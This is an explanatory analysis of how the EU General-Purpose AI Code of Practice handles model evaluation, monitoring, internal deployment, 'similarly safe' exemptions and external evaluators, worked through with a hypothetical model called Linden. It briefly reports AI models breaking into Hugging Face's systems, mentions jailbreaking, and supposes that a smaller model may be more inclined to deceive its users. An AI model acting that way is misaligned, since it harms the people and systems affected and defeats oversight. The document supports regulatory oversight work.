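A full assessment takes weeks, and a model changes many times before and after its release, so the Code lets companies use lighter-touch evaluations between full assessments. These are quicker tests that need not meet the quality rules of Appendix 3. In a hypothetical example, a company that has signed the Code starts the main training run of a model called "Linden" in January 2027, lets its own staff use the model from June, releases it in September 2027 and still sells it two years later. The company expects to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the systemic-risk threshold.

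### When the lifecycle starts

In late 2026, the company trains several small models to try out ideas. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) start the lifecycle only at the large pre-training run, so these experiments are not part of Linden's lifecycle. The July 2025 guidelines appear to be the current version. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since the Commission's page for the guidelines gives 18 July 2025.

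The lifecycle also includes all the company's later work on Linden. The European Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation (training one model to imitate another) and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. So giving an updated Linden a new name does not start a new lifecycle.

The testing schedule is part of the company's Safety and Security Framework. A company new to the Code has two weeks to notify the Commission and another four to approve the Framework, so it could be six weeks into the training run before it needs an approved schedule. That is about a third of a four-month run. A company with earlier models on the market should already have a Framework.

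### Testing at trigger points

Measure 1.2 requires the company to run lighter-touch evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" during training. Samwald and colleagues give automated tests as an example. The company does not have to assemble a specialist team or use state-of-the-art elicitation for these evaluations. Under Measure 1.1, its Framework must describe and justify the trigger points.

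A company can define trigger points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer) or affordances such as tools. The last three matter because changing them can make a model more dangerous without further training. Linden might be harmless when fifty researchers use it as a chatbot but could pose much more risk once five thousand employees can let it run code overnight.

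The Code lets the company choose the numbers. Suppose it tests Linden at every doubling of compute, at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is reasonable, since abilities tend to improve more with each doubling than with each fixed addition. But the last doubling takes up half the run, so at a steady pace the company would go two months without a test when the model is most capable. Adding a test every four weeks would limit the gap to four weeks with little extra work.

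Lighter tests in the middle of training are likely to underestimate the model. A model fresh from pre-training continues text and has not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may fail a question whose answer it has in some sense learned. Testers who lack the right prompting technique for one test will probably still lack it two months later, so repeating the test helps less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, three tests that each had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability would all miss it less than 3% of the time.

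The lighter standard is defensible because the company must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one, depending on the results of the quick tests and what it learns from incidents and monitoring. A quick test therefore only has to show whether a better test is needed, not that the model is safe. The Code does not specify which results should lead to more testing. A careful company would test further even on weak signs of danger, because a false alarm leads to only one better test, whereas a danger the quick test misses could go unnoticed until the full assessment.

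The results can also stop training. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must act early if it can foresee that they soon will not be. Some companies' frameworks weaken this requirement with a "marginal-risk" clause, which applies when a company considers advancing its own models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. According to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

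### Reusing earlier results

Before the September release, the company must complete the full assessment, but it does not have to repeat any part of Linden's earlier assessments that is "still appropriate". Its account of how an amateur might obtain a pathogen and its review of past cyberattacks will easily qualify, because neither depends on the exact state of the model. Test scores do depend on it, so a score from April is weak evidence of how the model performs after months of further training.

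The lighter-touch evaluations cannot replace those in the full assessment, because they met a lower standard. They can still help the company decide what to examine in the full assessment. A company could run some early tests to the full standard in the hope of reusing the results, but this works only if the model changes little afterwards.

The rule saves more work after release, when the company changes one thing at a time. If the company lets Linden control a user's computer, Linden's old hacking results no longer reliably show what it can do. Its old results on virology questions may still be reliable, although a model that can now search databases for itself might do better on those too. The company has to judge this for each risk, and it must keep track of its key decisions so that it can explain them if the AI Office asks.

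Measure 1.2 refers to previous assessments of "the model", which means the same model. Because the Commission treats all the company's later work on Linden as one lifecycle, the company can carry results over from version to version for years. A new large pre-training run creates a new model, and the wording doesn't cover results from the old one. Recital (c) is worded more loosely and might allow some reuse across models, but the Code has a separate procedure for comparing one model with another, and a company would be safer using that.

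### What forces a new full assessment

After release, the company continues with lighter-touch evaluations. Measure 7.6 determines when these are no longer enough and the company must update its Model Report on the basis of a new full assessment. Linden's first two years on the market might look like this:

| Date | Event | Evaluation required |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The company changes how Linden formats its answers | Lighter-touch evaluation and monitoring only |
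| December 2027 | The company lets Linden control users' computers | Full assessment before customers get the feature |
| June 2028 | Six months pass since the last Model Report | Full assessment, unless an exception applies |
| August 2028 | Criminals use a rival's similar model in a serious cyberattack | Full assessment within a reasonable time, if the attack undermines the case for Linden |
| October 2028 | The company releases a much more capable model | Full assessment of the new model; six-monthly updates for Linden end |
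| March 2029 | Researchers publish a far better test of biological skills | Full assessment within a reasonable time, if it casts doubt on the old results |
| September 2029 | Linden is still on sale | Lighter-touch evaluation and monitoring |

The general condition is that the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give five kinds of examples: a condition that the company named in the Model Report has come true; the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially; the way people use the model has changed materially; there has been a serious incident or a near miss; or developments such as better evaluation methods suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

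Taken literally, some of these examples are very broad. The incident or near miss may involve "a similar model", which could be a competitor's, so a near miss at one company might oblige every leading company to carry out a full assessment. It makes more sense to read the examples in light of the general condition. A break-in that relied on hacking capabilities Linden also has would then count, but one that exploited a flaw in a rival's customer database would not. This reading is also more proportionate, but it leaves the company to judge whether an incident undermines its own case for keeping the model on sale.

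If a signatory makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the full assessment before the change reaches the market. If anything else requires an update, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem to finish the assessment, though it must restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime if necessary. By contrast, the Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

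A company could also make many small changes that add up to a large one. If it compared each version only with the one before, it might never have to reassess the model. Measure 7.6 does not specify a baseline, but the sensible one is the model described in the last Model Report, since that is the model whose risks the company justified.

The six-monthly update reduces this problem for a company's best models. If a model is among the most capable that a signatory has on the market, the signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. There are three exceptions, and any one of them is enough:

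- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer, a status based on comparison with another model, for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The first exception does not contain the word "materially", so a change too small to force an immediate assessment can still make the six-monthly one necessary. Few flagship models are likely to qualify, because companies update them frequently. The second exception lets a company skip testing a model it is about to surpass. It depends on a planned release, and the Code does not specify what happens if that release is delayed. Presumably, the update would then fall due again.

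Once the company has a clearly better model on sale, Linden is no longer among its most capable models and the six-monthly duty ends. This is proportionate if less capable models pose less risk. But an attacker may prefer an older model that is easier to jailbreak, and Linden may still have millions of users. After the duty ends, a new full assessment depends on whether the company notices a reason for one. The company's yearly review of the Framework may help, because it must cover how the company expects its models to be used over the next 12 months. However, the review examines the company's procedures and does not require it to test Linden again.

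These details bind only signatories. For other providers, the European Commission has not defined the "regular intervals" at which it expects more thorough assessment. A non-signatory that reassessed its best model once a year would have to explain why this was adequate when its competitors reassessed theirs every six months.

### Monitoring after release

Tests before release show how a model responds to what testers thought to try. Once Linden has customers, the company can also see how people use the model. Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring from the day a model goes on the market until the company stops offering it. Companies must check whether the risks might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update, so they also discover most of the reasons for a new full assessment through monitoring.

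The Code leaves the choice of methods fairly open. Samwald and colleagues list user feedback, bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), searches of forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysis of inputs and outputs that protects privacy. Companies must consider the list but need not use every method on it. A company that offers its own product built on the model, such as a chatbot, must monitor the model inside that product. It must also give outside evaluators access to the model.

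On 17 July 2026, at a meeting of its taskforce with signatories of the Code, the AI Office presented how information about real use and behaviour can complement tests before release and contribute to systemic risk assessment, according to the CADE Project. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that such data can feed into several steps of the assessment. The article treats the meeting as making the obligations more concrete, which seems a little strong for what was mainly a presentation. Still, companies have good reason to take the presentation as a sign of what the AI Office expects. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August, covered the monitoring of models on the market.

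Usage data can make evaluation cheaper and more accurate by correcting the assumptions behind a test. The company may have tested Linden as a coding assistant, then found that many customers let it manage their servers. The company can then test that use properly and stop spending money on scenarios that turn out to be unrealistic.

Monitoring conversations provides much weaker evidence that a rare danger is absent. Suppose the company reviews 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no one seeking help with a weapon. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If Linden handles 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 30,000 such conversations daily. Automated filters can check all the traffic, but they mainly find what they were designed to detect. A skilled attacker may also split a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent.

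Monitoring also works best for models that the company runs on its own computers. If the company had published Linden's weights, anyone could run the model privately without sending usage logs back. The company would have to rely on public forums, incident reports and outside research. Its duty to monitor would end when it stopped offering the model, although downloaded copies would still work. Testing before release therefore has to cover more for an open model, because the company will learn less afterwards.

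### Models used only inside the company

Linden's staff start using the model in June, three months before its release. Such gaps are normal. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) mentions that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Whether Linden needs a full assessment in June or only in September depends on how one reads the Code and the Act.

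Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market" and does not mention internal use. On the narrow reading, the company can therefore let its staff use Linden after lighter-touch evaluation. On the broad reading, Measure 4.2 also covers internal use, because it allows a signatory to proceed with the "use" of a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and the Code's glossary defines use to include the signatory's own. That judgement must take into account risk identification and analysis, which includes state-of-the-art evaluations, so the company would in effect need to complete a full assessment before June.

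Measure 4.2 applies to "development" in the same way, which is a problem for the broad reading. If every decision to proceed required the whole process, the company would need a full assessment to continue training, and lighter-touch evaluation would have little purpose. The Code by itself probably does not require a full assessment before internal use, but it does require the company to judge the risks, and recital (c) suggests judging them more thoroughly as the stakes rise. Letting thousands of employees give Linden access to the company's code would justify much more than a few automated tests.

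The Act may still require the full assessment earlier if internal use counts as placing the model on the market. The straightforward argument against this reading is that the Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the market or put AI systems into service, and only the second phrase clearly covers a company's own use. The exclusion of research models and prototypes in Article 3(63) supports this argument, as does Recital 97, which provides that the duties for models should apply once the models are on the market.

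Pistillo nevertheless thinks that the Act covers most internal use. A model is of little use to a company's staff until someone connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that excluding such use would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

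This argument relies heavily on Recital 97. Pistillo points out, about a different passage, that a recital cannot override the articles of a law, and a company could raise the same objection here. The reply is that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. But it is also the source of the Commission's test for internal use, which exempts a model only if its use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

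Much therefore depends on the word "essential". A model used only for a trivial task, such as suggesting names for meeting rooms, is exempt on any reading. If Linden writes most of the code for the company's commercial products, it is hard to call inessential. If it helps to train the next commercial model, the company could argue that its researchers would have managed without it, only more slowly, but that argument becomes less convincing as AI takes over more of the research. Whether or not Linden is essential, the exemption does not apply if it screens job applicants in Dublin, because that affects people's rights.

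Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company builds and deploys solely for scientific research and development. The summary in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats this exemption as narrow. It might cover a model trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it, but it would not cover a general-purpose model that a company uses to improve its products, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research.

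Location could matter too. If only employees in California use Linden, the company has not supplied a system for its own use in the Union. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply to such a system if staff in Europe use its output. The Commission's test might also cover Linden if it is essential to a product the company sells in Europe, but it is not certain that the Act would apply in either case.

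It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases. The European Commission expects notification before training and assessment from the start of the run, but the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. In Apollo Research's view, training alone does not bring a model under the Act. A company that plans to sell Linden should act as a provider from January. If it decides in August that Linden is too dangerous to sell and keeps it for its own engineers, it could argue on this narrow reading that the duties no longer apply. The Act would then require the least testing for the most dangerous models, when proportionality calls for testing to increase with risk.

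Pistillo points out that AI researchers commonly assume the models companies use internally are often their most capable. Such a model can still cause harm outside the company, even if it is only used internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

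The AI Office would learn something about such models in any case, because the Model Report for a public model must describe how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. But this description is high-level and omits test results for the internal model. On balance, the broad reading of the Act is more persuasive for a model that does essential work on commercial products, and weaker for one that researchers study in isolation. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by stating in its guidelines whether using a model to build its commercial successor counts as essential.

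## Models judged no riskier than an earlier one

Appendix 2 of the Code releases a company from some of its duties for a new model if that model poses no materially greater risk than a suitable earlier model. The Code calls the earlier model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The comparison deals with one systemic risk at a time, so a new model can have this status for biological weapons without having it for cyberattacks. The company still cannot present its old model's test results as results for the new one.

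### Choosing the reference model

To serve as the reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It either went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 or completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. If it relies on a full assessment, the AI Office must also have received its Model Report.
- The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances and safeguards.
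- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The special treatment of older models was probably necessary, because no model had a Model Report when the Code appeared, and companies would otherwise have had nothing to compare new models with. But it also means a model can be a reference even if nobody has tested it to the Code's standard. A year of public use without a disaster is some evidence of safety, though weak evidence about rare harms.

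Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, before the cut-off, shows how this could work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that Anthropic had taken a precautionary view that the model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk, and had added safeguards to match. The Code judges a model's risk with its safeguards in place, so Claude Opus 4 could probably still serve as a reference for biological risk, but only for a new model with safeguards at least as good.

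A flagship model from mid-2025 is little help as a point of comparison for a company releasing a flagship in 2026, because the new model will be far more capable. It is more useful for small, cheap models, which may only now be reaching the level of the older flagships.

The Code assumes that a signatory has sufficient visibility into any model it developed itself, and into any other model for which it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. A signatory that downloads a competitor's open model gets the parameters but usually not the training data, so the assumption would not normally apply. The signatory could still argue that its visibility is sufficient, but it would have to allow for the information it lacks.

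The condition about other reasonable grounds covers more than monitoring after release and incident reports, the only examples in METR's template. Under the Code, a research paper showing that the reference model is more dangerous than its developer thought would also count.

### Comparing the two models

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- After identifying the new model's risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario for the risk in question.
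- On relevant "light-weight benchmarks" that are at least state of the art, the new model never scores higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

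The condition about scenarios accounts for new routes to harm that a test score may not reflect. For example, if the new model can operate laboratory robots and the old one could only answer questions, equal scores on a virology test do not mean the two models are equally safe.

Samwald and colleagues require companies to run the "light-weight" benchmarks for this comparison under Measure 3.2, which applies Appendix 3 in full, including state-of-the-art elicitation. These benchmarks are easy to confuse with the lighter-touch evaluations that companies run during training, which are exempt from Appendix 3. Companies may save effort by having a computer run and score the benchmarks, but not by testing less carefully. METR's template leaves out the reference to Measure 3.2, so a company that copied it could end up with scores that aren't reliable enough to support the status.

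The Code allows for error in two opposing ways. A negligible error can excuse a slightly higher score, which helps the company. But the company must also include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. These provisions are compatible if the margin depends on how precise the tests are, so that the new model may score about the same as the reference model when tests are very precise but must score clearly lower when they are noisy. The Code gives no figure for the margin.

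In the glossary, "model" usually covers all the versions that together create a risk, but in comparisons it means a single version. If a company sells a new model both with and without a web browser, it has to compare each version separately. It also cannot combine the high test scores of one old version with the strong safeguards of another to make the comparison easier to pass. But nothing in Appendix 2 prevents a company from using one reference model for biological risk and another for cyber risk.

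### What the status lifts and what it leaves

The status lifts these duties:

| Duty lifted | Where the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Having independent external evaluators test the model as part of a full assessment | Each risk for which the model has the status |
| Giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release | Each risk for which the model has the status |
| Updating the Model Report at least every six months | Only if the model has the status for every identified risk |
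| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | If the model has the status; the Code does not specify for how many risks |
| Publishing a summary of the Framework | Only if all the company's models have the status |

A model is judged no riskier than an earlier one for particular risks, so it is unclear whether meeting that standard for one risk exempts a company from publishing a summary of the Model Report. If it did, a company could withhold its cyber results because its model posed no more biological risk than the last one. Under Recital (i), the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so the exemption should probably require the model to meet the standard for every identified risk.

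The exemption from six-monthly updates will often make no difference, because a small model released alongside a flagship does not normally need them anyway. The exemption matters more when a company replaces its flagship with a cheaper model of about the same ability.

All the other duties remain. The company must still identify the new model's risks, write scenarios, run the benchmarks and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must test the model during training, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the choice of reference model and the new model's status. If the company later has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, it must carry out a new full assessment, whatever the model's status.

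A company need not follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. A model can qualify for this exemption without qualifying under Appendix 2, and vice versa.

### Whether the company can do less of its own testing

None of the listed exemptions covers the company's own evaluations. But if a reference model loses its status, Appendix 2 requires the company to complete all "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. The Code lists explicit exemptions but does not identify any part that a company may merely reduce. Either "reduced" is loose drafting, or the company may also do a less thorough internal evaluation of a model judged no riskier than an earlier one.

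Some readers of the Code take the more generous view. METR's template lets its hypothetical developer "conduct lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that a similarly safe model stays within established limits. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) also expects companies to have very little to do for such models.

The rest of the Code gives this view limited support. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations "in addition to internal model evaluations" but exempts similarly safe models only from the outside ones. Measure 3.2, which requires the internal evaluations, has no such exemption. "Reduced" could also mean something narrower, such as an outside evaluation that covers cyber risk but leaves out biology.

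Still, Measure 3.2 requires only methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", and a judgment that the model is no riskier than an earlier one is good evidence of what is appropriate. If a new model scores well below its reference model on every relevant biology test, has the same safeguards and creates no new risk scenario, a human uplift study is unlikely to add much, and the company could reasonably leave it out. It would still need to do the open-ended testing that Measure 3.2 requires, and any tests it ran would have to meet Appendix 3.

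On this reading, a company can run fewer kinds of tests but cannot lower their quality. If "lighter-touch" means the same in METR's template as in the Code, the template goes further, though METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

### An example with measurement error

Suppose the company behind Linden, the hypothetical model from the previous section, trains a smaller model called Linden Mini in early 2028. Linden Mini has its own large pre-training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is a new model and comes under the evaluation duty. The company then distils Linden into it by training it on Linden's answers. The company has completed a full assessment of Linden, which has a Model Report, and applies the same filters and refusal training to both models.

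The company runs two biology benchmarks and two cyber benchmarks on both models, with equally good elicitation:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Linden | Linden Mini | Plausible range for Mini's true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 400 | 72% | 61% | 4 to 18 points lower |
| Laboratory protocols | 200 | 65% | 50% | 5 to 25 points lower |
| Hacking challenges | 100 | 48% | 46% | 16 points lower to 12 points higher |
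| Finding flaws in code | 300 | 31% | 38% | 1 point lower to 15 points higher |

The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals. For each score *p* on *n* tasks, the sampling variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The company adds the two variances, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. For the virology questions, this gives 6.5 points on either side of the measured 11-point gap. The calculation treats the two results as independent, but both models answer the same questions, so comparing them question by question would usually give narrower ranges.

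In biology, Linden Mini performs worse than Linden even at the favourable end of both ranges. If the company also finds no new scenario or other relevant difference, Linden Mini qualifies as similarly safe for biological risk.

In the hacking challenges, Linden Mini also scored lower, by two points. This doesn't show that the company met the condition, because with only 100 tasks, Linden Mini could really be 12 points better. If the company required the whole range of plausible differences to be at or below zero, Linden Mini would need a score of 34% or less. With 1,000 tasks, a gap of about four and a half points would be enough. Spending a bit more to test on more tasks may therefore save the much larger cost of an outside evaluation.

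Linden Mini does not qualify as no riskier than the reference model for cyber risk, because all the relevant scores must be no higher than the reference model's and it scored seven points higher at finding flaws in code. More hacking challenges would not change that result. The company could argue that the gain is minor and does not materially increase the risk, but that would be difficult to defend when the range extends to 15 points.

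Linden Mini is also much cheaper to run, which is a reason for doubt, and none of these scores would reflect it. Suppose Linden solves a difficult challenge on 20% of attempts, while Linden Mini solves it on 10% at a tenth of the price. For the price of one attempt with Linden, an attacker can make ten with Linden Mini and, if the attempts are independent, has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk, so the company would have to consider the price difference under the condition about other differences. The difference matters less in biology, where an attacker cannot cheaply check ten protocols to see which one works.

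The company must therefore arrange an outside evaluation of Linden Mini for cyber risk, but not for biological risk. It must also make the same comparison for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation may be the hardest of the four to compare, because it has few established benchmarks.

If the company later decides to publish Linden Mini's weights, it cannot keep relying on the biology comparison. Users could remove the refusals from their own copies, whereas Linden runs only on the company's computers. This difference in safeguards and distribution could materially increase the risk, even though the test scores would be the same.

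### Small increases that add up

Because the Code tolerates minor gains, a company might try to pass the status from each model to the next. Suppose each new model scores two percentage points higher than the last on the 400 virology questions, a gain that is well within the measurement error and looks too small to matter. After ten new models, the score has risen from 61% to 81%. If every model could serve as the reference for the next, the company might reach a much more dangerous model without bringing in an outside evaluator for biological risk.

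Under the Code, a model that used the status can serve as a reference model only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A company could argue that it has, because the process includes the exemption from outside evaluation, and a company that validly uses the exemption has done everything the process requires.

The better argument is that the assessment remains incomplete, because the company must go back and complete the exempted and reduced parts of the full assessment if the reference model loses its status. On this reading, a similarly safe model cannot become a reference for the same risk until the company fills those gaps, so every reference model must either have a complete assessment or date from before July 2025. Linden Mini could be a reference for cyber risk, where outside evaluators tested it, but not for biological risk.

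Even if the AI Office accepted the more lenient argument, other rules would limit the drift:

- The company must check every model against its systemic risk tiers, which do not rise with each new model.
- The safety margin should rule out a series of gains that are all within the measurement error, since the true gains could be larger.
- A reference model loses its status if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, whatever the earlier comparisons showed.
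- The AI Office receives a Model Report with a justification for each model, so it can put the scores side by side.

The tiers provide the strongest protection because they are based on a model's own risk, not on a comparison with another model. But they work only if the company's tests can show that a model has reached a tier. If a company relied on the word "reduced" to cut back its internal evaluations at every step, as well as outside testing, it would weaken this protection too. This is another reason to interpret the word narrowly.

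The Code does not explicitly ban chains of comparisons, and it sets no limit on their length. The AI Office could settle this with one sentence of guidance requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested for the same risk. Models from before July 2025 would need a separate rule, because many of them may never have had such a test.

### When a reference model loses its status

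A reference model can lose its status when new evidence appears. Suppose researchers publish a far better test of biological skills in March 2029. The company runs it on Linden, and by April the results show that Linden's biological risk is not acceptable after all. Linden can then no longer serve as a reference for that risk.

The company has six months, until October 2029, to deal with Linden Mini. It can find another safe reference model to which Linden Mini compares well enough. Otherwise, it must treat Linden Mini as subject to all the Code's commitments and complete the parts of the full assessment it skipped or reduced, including the outside evaluation for biological risk.

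Six months is a long time, given that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations under the Code, but other rules may require the company to act sooner. It accepted Linden Mini's biological risk largely because it was lower than Linden's, so the discovery about Linden probably undermines the case for Linden Mini as well. If so, Measure 7.6 requires a new full assessment within a reasonable time, which may be well under six months. If the company can no longer judge the risk acceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict or withdraw the model without waiting for October. The six months are mainly useful when the problem affects only the reference model, such as a flaw in a filter that the newer model doesn't use.

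### From "safely derived" to "similarly safe"

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice proposed external testing for the largest models, according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The drafters added exceptions later. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

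By the third draft, the Code included comparisons with other models. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed signatories to consider "safe originator models" when analysing risks, and to obtain outside assessments unless a model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". For this draft, METR wrote an earlier version of its template, also called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. That version used the Code's term "safely derived models" for minor modifications of a model that the developer had already assessed. If the reasons for accepting the original model's risk clearly applied to the modified one, the developer could omit "some or all" of the usual processes.

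Under the final version, a model can qualify regardless of its origin. A company can train a model from scratch and still compare it with an older one, or even with another company's model if it knows enough about that model. This makes the concept broader, but also more demanding. A modified model does not qualify just because the changes are minor, and the company keeps most of its duties even if the model qualifies.

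Groups responding to the third draft wanted different things from the exception. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) welcomed the effort to avoid duplicate work on derived models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, was pleased that the draft made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed making outside assessment optional for everyone. It would have encouraged assessment only for models that pose additional risks compared with existing ones, and only if the provider lacked in-house expertise and could find a qualified assessor. The final Code also relies on a comparison with existing models, but uses it to exempt some models from a duty rather than to recommend assessment for others.

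### The saving and the weight on benchmarks

Campos shows why the exception is useful with the example of a company that trains large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that the largest model is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it can focus most of its effort on the largest. Without the exception, a company with three models and four specified risks would need outside evaluations for twelve combinations of model and risk. If the two smaller models qualify for the exception on every risk, it needs only four.

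The company can use the large model as a reference only after that model has completed its full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. If the company uses its option to send the full report up to 15 business days late, it may have to delay the smaller models or test them fully. It can, however, cover several models in one Model Report if its process for one is impossible to understand without the others.

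The exception also partly offsets a weakness of a fixed compute threshold, which more and more ordinary models cross. The third draft assumed that only a small number of models and providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. The exception cannot take ordinary models out of the systemic-risk class, but it reduces the work for those no more dangerous than a model the company has already assessed. It helps newcomers much less, because they have no earlier model and usually cannot get enough information about anyone else's.

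The main objection is that the comparison relies heavily on a few lightweight benchmarks. METR's template warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm. Saturated benchmarks are especially misleading, because an old model and a new one can both score near the top even if the new one is much better at harder tasks. A company should not count a saturated benchmark as state of the art for this purpose, but the Code does not expressly exclude it. The third draft's principles called for "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", because companies can find ways around them.

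In an ordinary evaluation, a company looks better if it elicits too little from its model. When the new model is compared with an older one, the company also benefits from eliciting a lot from the older model, because a higher reference score makes the test easier for the new one to pass. This is legitimate in itself, since attackers can use new techniques on old models too. But if the old model then scores much higher than it did originally, it may be more dangerous than the company believed when it accepted the risk, and may no longer be fit to serve as the reference. The Model Report should therefore give the reference model's original scores as well as the new ones.

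The condition about other differences makes up for some of the weaknesses of benchmarks, but it covers only differences that are known or give reasonable grounds for concern. A company that examines its model less closely will know of fewer differences. This is a particular problem for loss of control, which depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A smaller model may be worse at planning but more inclined to deceive its users, and a test of planning would not reveal that inclination.

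These objections matter little when a small model scores far below its reference model on several good tests and has the same safeguards. They are serious when a new model is about as capable as the company's flagship, because a small error could hide a real increase in risk, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found it. The AI Office should accept brief justifications for small models and demand much more for models near the frontier.

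The public may not be able to tell which companies use the exception. Companies submit their justification to the AI Office in the Model Report, and a company whose model qualifies for the exception on every risk does not have to publish even a summary.

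## Outside evaluators and when a provider may go without them

If a new model does not qualify as similarly safe for a given risk, Appendix 3.5 of the Code normally requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it for that risk before release, in addition to the company's own evaluations. The external tests must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the internal ones. The Code sets no minimum number of evaluators, so one organisation could cover all four specified risks if it had enough expertise in each, although experts in biological risks are seldom also experts in cyberattacks.

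### Who counts as independent and qualified

An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its associated companies, and is otherwise free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions. A subsidiary clearly fails this test. A nonprofit that charges the company a fee is a harder case. The fee is a financial tie, but the Code refers to "dependence", which suggests that the test is how much the evaluator would lose if the company took its business elsewhere. The Code gives no percentage, but an evaluator can risk displeasing an AI company that provides 5% of its income, and probably not one that provides 60%.

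AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories from an industry group of evaluators, would bar evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. It would allow a fixed fee but bar any payment that depends on the findings. The Code does not mention payment that depends on findings, but an evaluator who earns more for a favourable report is hardly free from the company's control.

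A qualified evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. The experience requirement makes it hard for new organisations to enter the field, although they can gain some experience by testing open models.

The AI Office is trying to make these criteria more precise. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, the feedback was positive, but participants also raised questions and concerns, suggested clarifications to the scoring system, and commented on the criteria for financial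 and management independence. The AI Office describes its views as open to change, so a company cannot yet rely on a good score to establish that an evaluator qualifies. The system concerns evaluators that companies engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop expressly left out experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

### Access before release and reports to the AI Office

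Outside evaluators should get access, information, time and computing power on the same terms as the company's own team. The company may still apply its protections against theft of the model's parameters by insiders.

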